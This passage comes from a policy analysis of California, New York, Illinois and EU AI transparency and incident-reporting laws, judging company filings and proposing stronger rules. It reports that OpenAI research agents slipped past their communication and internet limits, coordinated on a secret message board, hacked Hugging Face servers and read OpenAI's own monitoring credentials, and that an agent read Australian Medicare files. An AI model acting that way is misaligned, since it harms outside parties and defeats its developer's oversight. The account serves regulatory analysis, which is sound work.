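The New York entries follow the amended act, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In Illinois, SB 315 became the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its framework requirement starts on 1 January 2028. The transparency report has no date of its own, so it is due from 2027, even though it mostly summarises assessments under a framework that Illinois won't require until 2028. This gap in dates matters little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

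### What California asks about training data

California's AB 2013 covers far more companies than the frontier laws do because it has no compute or revenue threshold. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111* requires anyone who develops a generative AI system to post documentation of its training data before offering the system to Californians, free or paid. The requirement applies to systems released since January 2022. The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and military systems available only to federal bodies. The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that it also exempts tools a company offers only to its own affiliates.

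The documentation must contain a twelve-item "high-level summary" of the datasets. The developer must give the sources or owners of the data, whether it bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. It must give the number and types of data points and state whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate information about groups of consumers. It must also explain how the data serve the system's purpose, how it cleaned or changed them, when it first used them, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

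The law is hard to interpret because it doesn't define "high-level". Conventus Law points out that the law also has no compliance mechanism and no provision on trade secrets. An earlier draft required a "description of each dataset". According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators replaced that wording because a detailed list might let competitors work out what went into a model. The firm still doubts that a single summary of all the datasets satisfies the law, since a list of sources would not show who supplied which dataset.

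A useful answer can be short. A developer could write, for example, "Web pages in 40 languages, gathered by our own crawler from March 2023 to May 2025; 8 to 12 trillion tokens, many under copyright and some containing personal information; first used in June 2025." This invented entry covers seven of the twelve items for one dataset without naming any website, and ten entries of this length would fit on two pages.

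### How OpenAI and Anthropic answered

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is fewer than 300 words long and covers all the company's systems. OpenAI writes that its data come from public sources, third-party partners, users, and its own trainers and researchers, and that it also uses synthetic data. The datasets contain "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video. OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. Because the summary doesn't describe each system separately, a reader can't tell when OpenAI collected the data for any particular model, or whether its image generators and chatbots were trained on the same data.

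OpenAI does not name any datasets or partners. It announced in 2023 that it had licensed part of the Associated Press's news archive, so naming that source would not have revealed anything new.

Anthropic's filing is longer and addresses the items in order. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compares the two filings and notes that Anthropic discloses using a general-purpose web crawler, while OpenAI doesn't specify how it collects public data. Anthropic also describes tools for obscuring sensitive information. But it names no datasets either, and some of the additional text provides no further information.

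Johnston goes through the filing item by item in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* Anthropic gives the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens". Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Johnston thinks Anthropic's figure is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. The statement may be true, since 15 trillion is 15,000 billion, but it is useless as a range. For the dates of collection, Anthropic refers readers to each model's system card, but Johnston found none in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. He couldn't find the dates of first use in the filing or the card.

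The filing's treatment of books is more serious. Anthropic writes that its data "may include" material covered by other people's intellectual property rights. By then, litigation had revealed that the company had downloaded pirated books, and it faced a $1.5 billion settlement. It had also bought printed books to scan them. Johnston argues that the filing leaves out the scanning, because it lists only web crawling and commercial arrangements with third parties as sources of outside data. Anthropic could reply that a bookseller is a third party, but readers could not learn from such a general category that the company had scanned books.

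Johnston, a critic, suspects that Claude wrote Anthropic's filing, based on its style and an AI detector, but he considers it possibly the best of those he read. OpenAI's is more informative about size and dates, though, while Anthropic's has more on crawling and privacy. Neither would help a researcher much. xAI, whose filing Johnston also found vague, is challenging the law in court, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

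### The European form

The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a form the EU supplies. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form a "common minimal baseline". Under the Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), companies must complete the form before they put a model on the European market and must link to earlier versions of the summary. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* explains that the form has separate sections for public datasets, licensed private data and content scraped from websites. In the section on scraped content, large companies list the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of content they took from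 each.

The form gives companies less room to be vague about size because they have to tick a band. Google ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text for Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta did the same for Muse Spark, according to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a website that collects the answers. Microsoft's Phi-4 models are in the band below. But the top band has no upper limit, so the answer does little to distinguish one frontier model from another. DeepSeek's V3, with 14.8 trillion tokens, would fall in the same band as a model trained on 100 trillion.

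The summaries vary in quality even though they follow a common form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, set out a method for judging them by how well they help people exercise rights such as copyright and data protection. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. It gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's for Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. It gave the summary for Apertus, an open model from a Swiss public research initiative, an A and an A+.

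The grades reflect one research group's priorities. Apertus's developers set out to make their data public, so they could answer in full without giving up trade secrets. Their grade shows that a developer can answer the form well, though a commercial company would give up more by doing so.

The AI Accountability Lab couldn't find summaries for another 46 models that it thinks need one, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It calls this analysis preliminary, and it may have missed some summaries because each company publishes in its own place and format. A law could avoid this problem by requiring companies to send the regulator a link and the regulator to keep a public list. Fines have been possible in the EU since August 2026, and the AI Office is investigating compliance, according to the lab, which cites the news service Euractiv.

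Neither law was written mainly for people who study catastrophic risk. Johnston complains that California requires developers to disclose when they first used a dataset, but not whether it includes information about biological weapons or questions from benchmarks later used to test the model. Safety researchers would want to know both. If the test questions were in a model's training data, its score is poor evidence of what it can do. A frontier law could require developers to disclose how much of the training data concerned pathogens, how they filtered it and how they checked for leaked test questions, without requiring a list of websites.

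### Safety frameworks

The frontier laws concentrate on testing. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how it "approaches" ten matters. The central ones are how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews the test results and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover outside assessors, standards, protection of unreleased weights, response to safety incidents, internal governance, updates to the framework, and risks from internal use, including a model that gets around its developer's oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

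The Illinois General Assembly copied this list almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten matters but requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company that only had to describe its approach to outside testing could write "we consult external experts where appropriate". Under New York's wording, it would presumably have to explain which experts it consults, and when. No court has interpreted that wording. But companies are likely to write one framework for all three states, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects the laws to work as a de facto national standard, so New York's wording could also improve what companies publish in California.

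Anthropic's 2025 rule on weapons shows that the California wording requires little precision. The rule calls for stronger safeguards if a model gives significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. That identifies a capability and a threshold, which is most of what the statute requires on the subject. But two honest companies could apply the rule to the same test results and disagree. One might consider the help significant if a chemistry graduate finished a task in half the time, while the other might wait until she could do something she otherwise couldn't do at all. Anthropic applied the rule cautiously to Claude Opus 4, but a company with the same rule in its framework could require proof of danger before strengthening its safeguards. The statute doesn't require companies to define their terms more closely, though they may.

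The penalties make vague promises more attractive to developers. All three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and a precise promise is easier to break. If one company promises to test its best model every four months, another promises to test "regularly", and both go five months without testing, only the first has clearly broken its promise.

New York's legislators wrote in their findings that developers' voluntary disclosures were not always consistent or sufficient, and they called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". The act sets no common format, tests or units for them. However, it lets the DIGIT office consider further publication requirements, so officials could supply a format by regulation.

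One solution would be to name the tests in the law. Readers could then compare companies directly, and a company couldn't choose the test on which it did best. But tests quickly become too easy for new models. OpenAI's o3 could solve most of the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2024, so if a law had relied on them, regulators would soon have learned very little from the results. Developers also have an incentive to train for a fixed test, and the most important weapons-related tests can't be public.

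Letting companies describe their practices freely avoids those problems but produces the sentences discussed above. A better rule would let the company choose the test but make it commit to that choice in advance. For each severe risk, the framework would have to name the test, the result that triggers action, the action and the person who decides. A company might write that it will withhold a model if novices using it complete twice as many steps of a laboratory exercise as novices using only the internet. Experts could argue about whether that threshold is too high, and anyone could later check the result against the promise.

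The company could still revise its framework. California, New York and Illinois already require a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under that deadline, a company could relax a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 5 March and publish the change on 31 March. For almost four weeks, the public would be comparing the model's results with a threshold the company no longer used. Legislators could prevent this by requiring companies to publish a change before relying on it.

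### Transparency reports

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must give in its transparency report its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most companies would publish all of this anyway to sell the product. Customers can learn from it, for example, that a developer doesn't intend its model for medical diagnosis, but the information has little to do with catastrophic risk.

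Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else they did to follow the framework. They can include these in a system card. A very short version might read: "We assessed the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under our framework. It remained below our thresholds. One outside organisation took part. Senior staff reviewed the findings before release." This addresses all four required summaries. A regulator might object that it is too thin, but the statutes don't specify what a summary must contain.

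The company would break the law if the sentences were materially false or misleading, unless it wrote them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. This protects readers from lies more than from omissions. Readers still couldn't tell whether the model was just under the biological threshold or far below it, or whether the outside organisation had tested the model for an afternoon or a month. Requiring the score, the threshold and the evaluator's access for each test would add perhaps a page.

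Illinois also requires the summaries in a "machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims". This is sensible, because researchers could then collect results from many reports automatically. But the act doesn't define the format or specify common fields. A company could arguably comply by putting its four sentences in a data file, even if they omit the scores needed for comparison. The state would need to publish a template with a place for each test, result and threshold.

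Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice send their model reports to the AI Office. These reports can be more specific than public ones because they can include details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. Their value to everyone else depends on whether officials read them closely and act on what they find.

### Before release or on the day

All three states let a developer publish its transparency report when it releases the model. Customers then have the report when they decide whether to use the model, and later readers can check what the company knew. But nobody outside the company can object in time to affect the release.

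Requiring publication two weeks earlier would give outsiders that chance. But developers often adjust and test a model until shortly before release, so an early deadline would force them to either delay the model after the last test or report on a version that differs from the one they release. It would also reveal their plans to competitors. A confidential filing before release, followed by a public report on release day, would keep those plans private. The filing would be useful only if the regulator had staff to read it and some power to respond, and the publication rules in the three states don't let officials hold back a model.

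The definition of release matters as much as the deadline. In New York and Illinois, a developer deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A limited release to a dozen banks therefore triggers the report. Access primarily for developing or evaluating the model doesn't, and Illinois also exempts access for research. The exception is necessary because a company shouldn't have to publish test results before outside testers can start work. But a company could call a three-month preview for 50 corporate customers an evaluation. A legislator could prevent this by treating a model as deployed once anyone pays to use it or relies on it for ordinary work.

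### When a model changes

A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. SB 53 and its counterparts don't define the phrase. They require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial, so each company largely sets its own standard. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models but don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may have no stated test for judging whether a new report was required.

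In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model overly flattering. The update affected a great many users, but a framework concerned only with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control might reasonably not count it as a substantial change, because it gave the model no new dangerous ability.

AB 2013 applies a different test. Goodwin explains that it covers an update that "materially changes" a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. An update could therefore require a company to publish new information about its training data but not about its safety tests.

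The state definitions also concern the model itself, but some important changes happen around it. A developer might leave the weights alone but remove a filter that blocked questions about viruses, or connect the model to software that lets it operate a computer. Either change could increase the danger more than months of further training. A clearer law would list the changes that require a new report, such as doing much more training, removing a safeguard that the earlier report relied on, or giving the model a new ability to act without human approval. Routine fixes would stay exempt so that companies didn't have to publish a report every week.

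The publication sections don't explicitly require a company to revise a report when it learns the report was wrong. If a researcher shows in June that a safeguard described in a March report is easy to defeat, the company can leave the report on its website unchanged, provided it doesn't repeat the claim. Incident rules would apply only if something much worse had happened. Legislators could require developers to publish a dated correction within, say, 30 days of confirming an error that affects their conclusions about risk.

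### Redactions and the case for leaving things out

All three frontier laws let a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

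California and New York don't appoint anyone to review these decisions. The company keeps the originals, and officials would normally see them only in an investigation or a lawsuit. In Illinois, from 2028, an outside auditor chosen and paid by the company may read the unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The state agency and the attorney general get a redacted copy of the audit report, so the auditor will be the only outsider in the three states with a routine right to check what a company has redacted.

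The rules on redaction also apply only to text that the company has decided to write. If a developer prepares a table of 20 test results and blacks out three, it must explain the gaps and keep the originals. A developer that writes only "the model performed below our thresholds" has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to explain what it left out. The more open company takes on more work and attracts more suspicion. A law can correct this by listing each required fact, so that a missing number counts as a redaction that needs a reason.

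AB 2013 has no redaction clause. That may partly explain the filings by OpenAI and Anthropic, because a company that can't openly withhold a fact is more likely to describe it in general terms. Companies do have real commercial reasons to withhold some details. Goodwin calls the choice and treatment of training data the "secret recipe" of a model, and reports that developers fear competitors could use detailed disclosures to reconstruct their methods. This concern is strongest for the exact mixture of datasets and the way a company filters them. It is much weaker for the total size of the data, which Google and Meta already disclose as ranges under the EU's rules, or for the years in which the company collected it.

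Developers have better grounds for withholding some safety results. A biological test may consist of questions whose correct answers would help somebody make a weapon. Publishing them with the model's best answers would distribute the information the developer was trying to control. The questions could also end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. A description of a successful jailbreak is dangerous for as long as the jailbreak works.

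The developer rarely has to hide a test's result. It can keep the questions private and still publish how many there were, the proportion the model answered correctly and how experts scored. For a jailbreak, it can state how many attempts the testers needed, then publish the method once it has fixed the fault. If even a score would help an attacker choose between models, the developer can give the score only to the regulator.

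Flexibility also has value while the science is immature. A small set of mandatory tests could stop companies from trying better ones, and staff might spend their time filling in obsolete forms instead of improving tests. These are good reasons to let developers choose their methods, but not to let them conceal which methods they chose or what results they got.

A workable law would therefore require developers to publish a report with any redactions marked and give officials the complete version. California, New York and Illinois already have confidential channels for large developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use, but none requires developers to submit unredacted transparency reports this way.

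## Requiring reports of incidents and internal use

A transparency report describes a model on the day of its release, so it can't cover later failures or models the company never releases. California, New York and Illinois therefore also require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to a state office, and large developers to send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

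SB 53 keeps both kinds of report confidential by exempting them from public records requests (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025). The legislators' stated reason is that publication could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". A report might describe a weakness in a company's defences that attackers could still use. Confidentiality also makes it easier for a company to report early, while it is still unsure what went wrong. But other developers may have the same weakness and never hear about it. California officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not provide for warning other developers.

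### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition matters more than the deadline, because a company has no deadline for an event outside the definition. California, New York and Illinois use the same one. A critical safety incident is any of these events:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
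- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Property includes intangible property such as data, but a fall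 in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If foreign spies copied the weights of the world's best model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the weights clause until somebody was hurt. The catastrophe clause is ambiguous. On the most natural reading, a catastrophic risk "materializes" only when an event of the required size happens, so $900 million in damage would not qualify. A broader reading would cover any harm from a model that posed such a risk, but a company's lawyers are unlikely to choose it.

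New York nearly adopted a much wider definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as legislators passed it, would have required reports of stolen or escaped weights, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, unauthorised use, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". An event counted even if nobody had been hurt, provided it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Hochul's amendments replaced this definition with California's.

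The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report a different range of events, which it calls serious incidents. These are incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One death is enough, and a large leak of personal data could also qualify.

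### When each clock starts

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | DIGIT |
| Illinois | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
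| All three states, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer discovers the danger | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | The company learns that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

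A company can suspect an incident for some time before it is sure. In California, it could argue that it "discovers" an incident only when its investigation ends. Illinois prevents this by starting the reporting period once the company has facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) starts the period at a determination "or" a reasonable belief, so a company might claim that it can choose the later one. A court would probably reject that argument because it would make the reasonable-belief test pointless, but DIGIT could rule it out by regulation.

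A 72-hour report will often contain little detail, because the company may not yet know how the incident happened. The states require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report but doesn't have to. The EU's code of practice is better designed on this point. Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

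### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. It had turned off internet access and communication between agents in many of the training environments. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents still used its research infrastructure to reach the internet and send each other messages. One of these models, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, was the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face. CyberScoop reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

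The agents were trying to solve a test of hacking skill. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

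OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the compromise to 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside the company on 19 July, concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it. Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that, after this announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI itself was affected.

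SB 53 was already in force in California, so it may have applied to the incident. The weights clause and the loss-of-control clause don't apply, because no death or injury has been reported. The catastrophe clause fits the agents' conduct, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, but the known damage, to 41 servers and four repositories, appears to be far below the $1 billion threshold.

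The case for reporting is fairly strong under the remaining clause, on deception. The agents got around OpenAI's limits on communication and coordinated on what Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls a secret messaging board. OpenAI could argue that finding a gap in a network's defences is not deception, but that argument applies less easily to a hidden channel. Much depends on whether the agents tried to conceal the channel from staff or used whatever worked.

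OpenAI would struggle to use the exception for evaluations, because it covers only those designed to elicit deception of the developer, and the agents were taking part in one designed to measure hacking. Its best argument may be that the attack didn't demonstrate a materially increased risk of a catastrophe on the scale the law requires. That is hard to accept when hundreds of agents had just attacked a real company without anyone asking them to, but the statute gives no test for how much risk is enough.

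The definition also requires a frontier model. OpenAI describes Internal Model 1 as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests both are on the same side of the 10^26 FLOP threshold but doesn't establish which side.

If the incident qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, its report to California was due by 4 August. New York and Illinois would have required one by 23 July, or by 22 July if the suspicious activity on 19 July was enough to support a reasonable belief. OpenAI's public statement came before all these deadlines, though it would not have replaced a report to the state. A shorter deadline would therefore have achieved little. Most of the delay came in the week between the end of the compromise and OpenAI's realisation that its own agents were responsible, before any of these reporting periods would have started. A law could shorten that delay only by requiring developers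 to monitor their agents.

The reportable event may have happened earlier, when agents first evaded OpenAI's limits in May or June, because the deception clause doesn't require an outside victim. If staff understood then what the agents were doing, and if their behavior showed enough added risk, the California report could have been due before the attack began. This is the most valuable kind of report, because officials could have asked how OpenAI was containing its agents while there was still time to prevent the attack.

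OpenAI eventually published far more than any of the states would have required. Its technical report runs to 37 pages, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the first signs in May and June, as well as 19 July, when, according to Axios, the agents found a recently disclosed vulnerability in a machine underlying their test environment. A regulator investigating the incident could have chosen which dates to examine.

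### The Medicare files

The events in Australia were less dramatic, but OpenAI took much longer to disclose them. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent read files in a case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event.

The incident would probably not have been reportable in any of the three states, even if all their laws had been in force and the agent ran on a frontier model. Reading files causes no bodily injury and, on its own, nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The deception clause could apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that only followed a link into a badly protected system would not meet that test.

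If the incident had qualified, California's deadline would have fallen between 16 August and 15 September, depending on when in August OpenAI learned of it. A report on 10 September would have been on time only if OpenAI learned of the incident on or after 26 August. Under the 72-hour rules, the deadline would have been 3 September at the latest, so the same report would have been at least a week late.

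| Rule, applied as if in force | Hugging Face: reportable? | Deadline if so | Medicare: reportable? | Deadline if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Quite possibly, for deception | 4 August | Probably not | 16 August to 15 September |
| New York, as amended | Quite possibly, for deception | 23 July | Probably not | 4 August to 3 September |
| Illinois | Quite possibly, for deception | 23 July | Probably not | 4 August to 3 September |
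| New York's 2025 bill | Almost certainly | 23 July | Possibly | 4 August to 3 September |
| EU code of practice | Probably, if the model was covered | 25 July | Uncertain | 6 August to 5 September |

The EU dates use the code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the code, but Internal Model 1 was never on the European market. The duty to report may therefore depend on what part GPT-5.6 Sol played in the attack and whether it was on sale in Europe by then. In the Medicare case, the main doubt is whether reading the files was a serious enough breach. The 24-hour rule would not have applied in either case unless the agents had put someone in physical danger.

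Even a timely report to California would not have helped Australia, because the state laws don't require a developer to tell the owner of a system when the developer's model breaks into it. Other laws or contracts may require this. A government can't check for damage or notify the people affected until it knows about the intrusion. Legislators could require developers to notify the owner within 72 hours of learning that a model has entered a system without permission, and to send the state a copy of the notice.

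That rule would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents without anyone having to decide what counts as deception. It would also produce many minor reports, since agents that browse the internet will sometimes open things they shouldn't. A short form would be enough for those, and companies would file a full report if the agent took data, changed anything or got around a safeguard. The rule would apply to more than one company, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

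### Models used only inside the company

Internal Model 1 would never have had a transparency report, because OpenAI didn't intend to release it. The states deal with such models through confidential summaries. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. New York and Illinois require the state to agree to a different schedule, so a company can't decide on its own to report only once a year.

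The laws don't specify what a summary must contain. An informative one might read: "From April to June, 40 researchers used an unreleased model whose agents could run code on our cluster. In two training runs, agents reached the internet despite our restrictions. We closed the route on 12 June. We have not yet tested whether others remain." This invented example would give an official several questions to ask. A company could instead write only that it assessed its internal models and found the risk acceptable, and the laws don't clearly forbid so short an answer.

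The statutes don't define "internal use", so developers also have to decide what it means. It clearly covers staff using an unreleased model to write software. It is less clear whether it covers training or testing a model, which is what OpenAI was doing when its agents misbehaved. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that only a small number of staff used Internal Model 1, for internal research. That suggests OpenAI regards the research as use, but another developer could take a narrower view. The definition should include any training or testing in which a model can run code or reach other computers.

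Quarterly summaries are also too slow to alert officials to an attack. If a company files at the end of each quarter, officials would not read about a mid-July attack until 30 September, unless it also counted as a critical safety incident. The summaries are more useful for spotting gradual changes, such as a company giving its agents more permissions each quarter while the number of people supervising them stays the same.

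### AI that helps build the next model

One of the most important internal uses is AI research. If a company's models do more of the work of building their successors, its capabilities may advance faster than outsiders expect, and its staff may understand less about how each new model was built. In 2025, Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research warned that this could happen without the public or the government noticing.

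SB 53 covers automated research only indirectly. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists three kinds of conduct, and automated research is not one of them. A company therefore has to discuss automated research only if it has assessed it as a route to one of the three, such as a model evading control. A developer could comply without disclosing that its models ran most of its experiments.

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the plan would give the federal government a closer look at this work. At the time, a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

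Choosing what to measure is the hard part. The share of a company's code that AI writes is easy to report but can mislead. A company where AI writes half the code and decides which experiments to run has handed over more control than one where AI writes 90 per cent of the code but people choose every experiment. It would be more useful to report which research decisions need a person's approval, how much computing power agents can use without approval, and how often reviewers reject the agents' work. A company should also have to report how long its main research steps take, because falling times would be the most direct sign that automation is speeding up progress.

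The filings should be required but kept confidential, since developers will object that their research methods are among their most valuable secrets. The existing quarterly summaries could include answers to the same few questions each time, so that officials could follow the trend at each company. Companies would still be assessing themselves, and one that feared new restrictions would have reason to understate its AI's role by describing it as an assistant. Officials would need access to some of the underlying records to check the answers.

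### Whistleblowers

All these reports depend on what a company notices and chooses to describe, but employees can supply what it leaves out. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. OpenAI had also required departing staff to agree not to criticise it or risk losing their vested shares. It dropped this practice after the press reported it.

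SB 53 protects an employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also protects an employee who reports that a developer has violated the law's disclosure rules. In both cases, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe the claim, but the claim doesn't have to be correct. The developer may not retaliate against the employee or use a contract to prevent the report.

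The law protects only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters 2025). A member of the team that tests models for biological risks qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the training cluster and finds agents exchanging secret messages may not. An outside contractor probably doesn't. The engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law, but it protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, so she would be safer reporting that the company had failed to file an incident report than reporting a danger it had no duty to disclose.

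The new protection applies when a covered employee reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, but not when the employee tells a journalist. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any accused of wrongdoing.

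If an employee sues for retaliation, she must show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. These rules help because a company can nearly always find another reason for dismissing someone. A court can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and a successful employee can recover legal fees.

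The Illinois General Assembly copied the protection and added the state's emergency agency to the list of recipients, but left out California's special rules on proof and temporary relief. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's act contains no whistleblower protections, but the state's general labour law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since 2022, that law has also covered former employees and independent contractors, so in that respect a contractor testing models in New York may have better protection than one in California. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office also has a channel for anonymous reports.

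No retaliation suit under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how often employees have used the law, because their reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests.

### What California has received

The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed its own report, but the office is required to review only developers' reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page that leads to the portal, doesn't give the number of reports received. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported the July attack, or whether any company has reported anything.

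The first official figures should come in 2027. From 1 January, the office must send the legislature and governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. New York's first incident report is due a year later and Illinois's by January 2029. California must combine and anonymise the information in its reports, but anonymising it is difficult when the law covers so few companies. A sentence about hundreds of agents attacking another AI company would identify OpenAI, so officials may leave out the details that other developers most need.

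Even a total would be informative. Newsom's office has mentioned dozens of escapes. If the first annual report includes only two or three critical safety incidents, then probably either the definition excludes most of what worries the governor or companies aren't reporting what they should. Legislators could find out which by asking the office that receives the reports to compare its files with the incidents companies have disclosed publicly.

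## Choosing between state and federal rules, and meeting legal challenges

All American laws requiring frontier developers to disclose their safety practices are state laws, and Congress could replace them. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute can displace, or "preempt", state law on the same subject. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states require more (floor preemption), or it can set the only permitted standard, displacing both stricter and weaker state rules (ceiling preemption).

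California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. If Congress required safety frameworks and incident reports as a floor, states could add to them and AB 2013 would survive. In June 2026, two members of the House proposed a ceiling instead. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one sponsor's office named AB 2013 as a law the proposal would preempt.

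### From the June draft to the November outline

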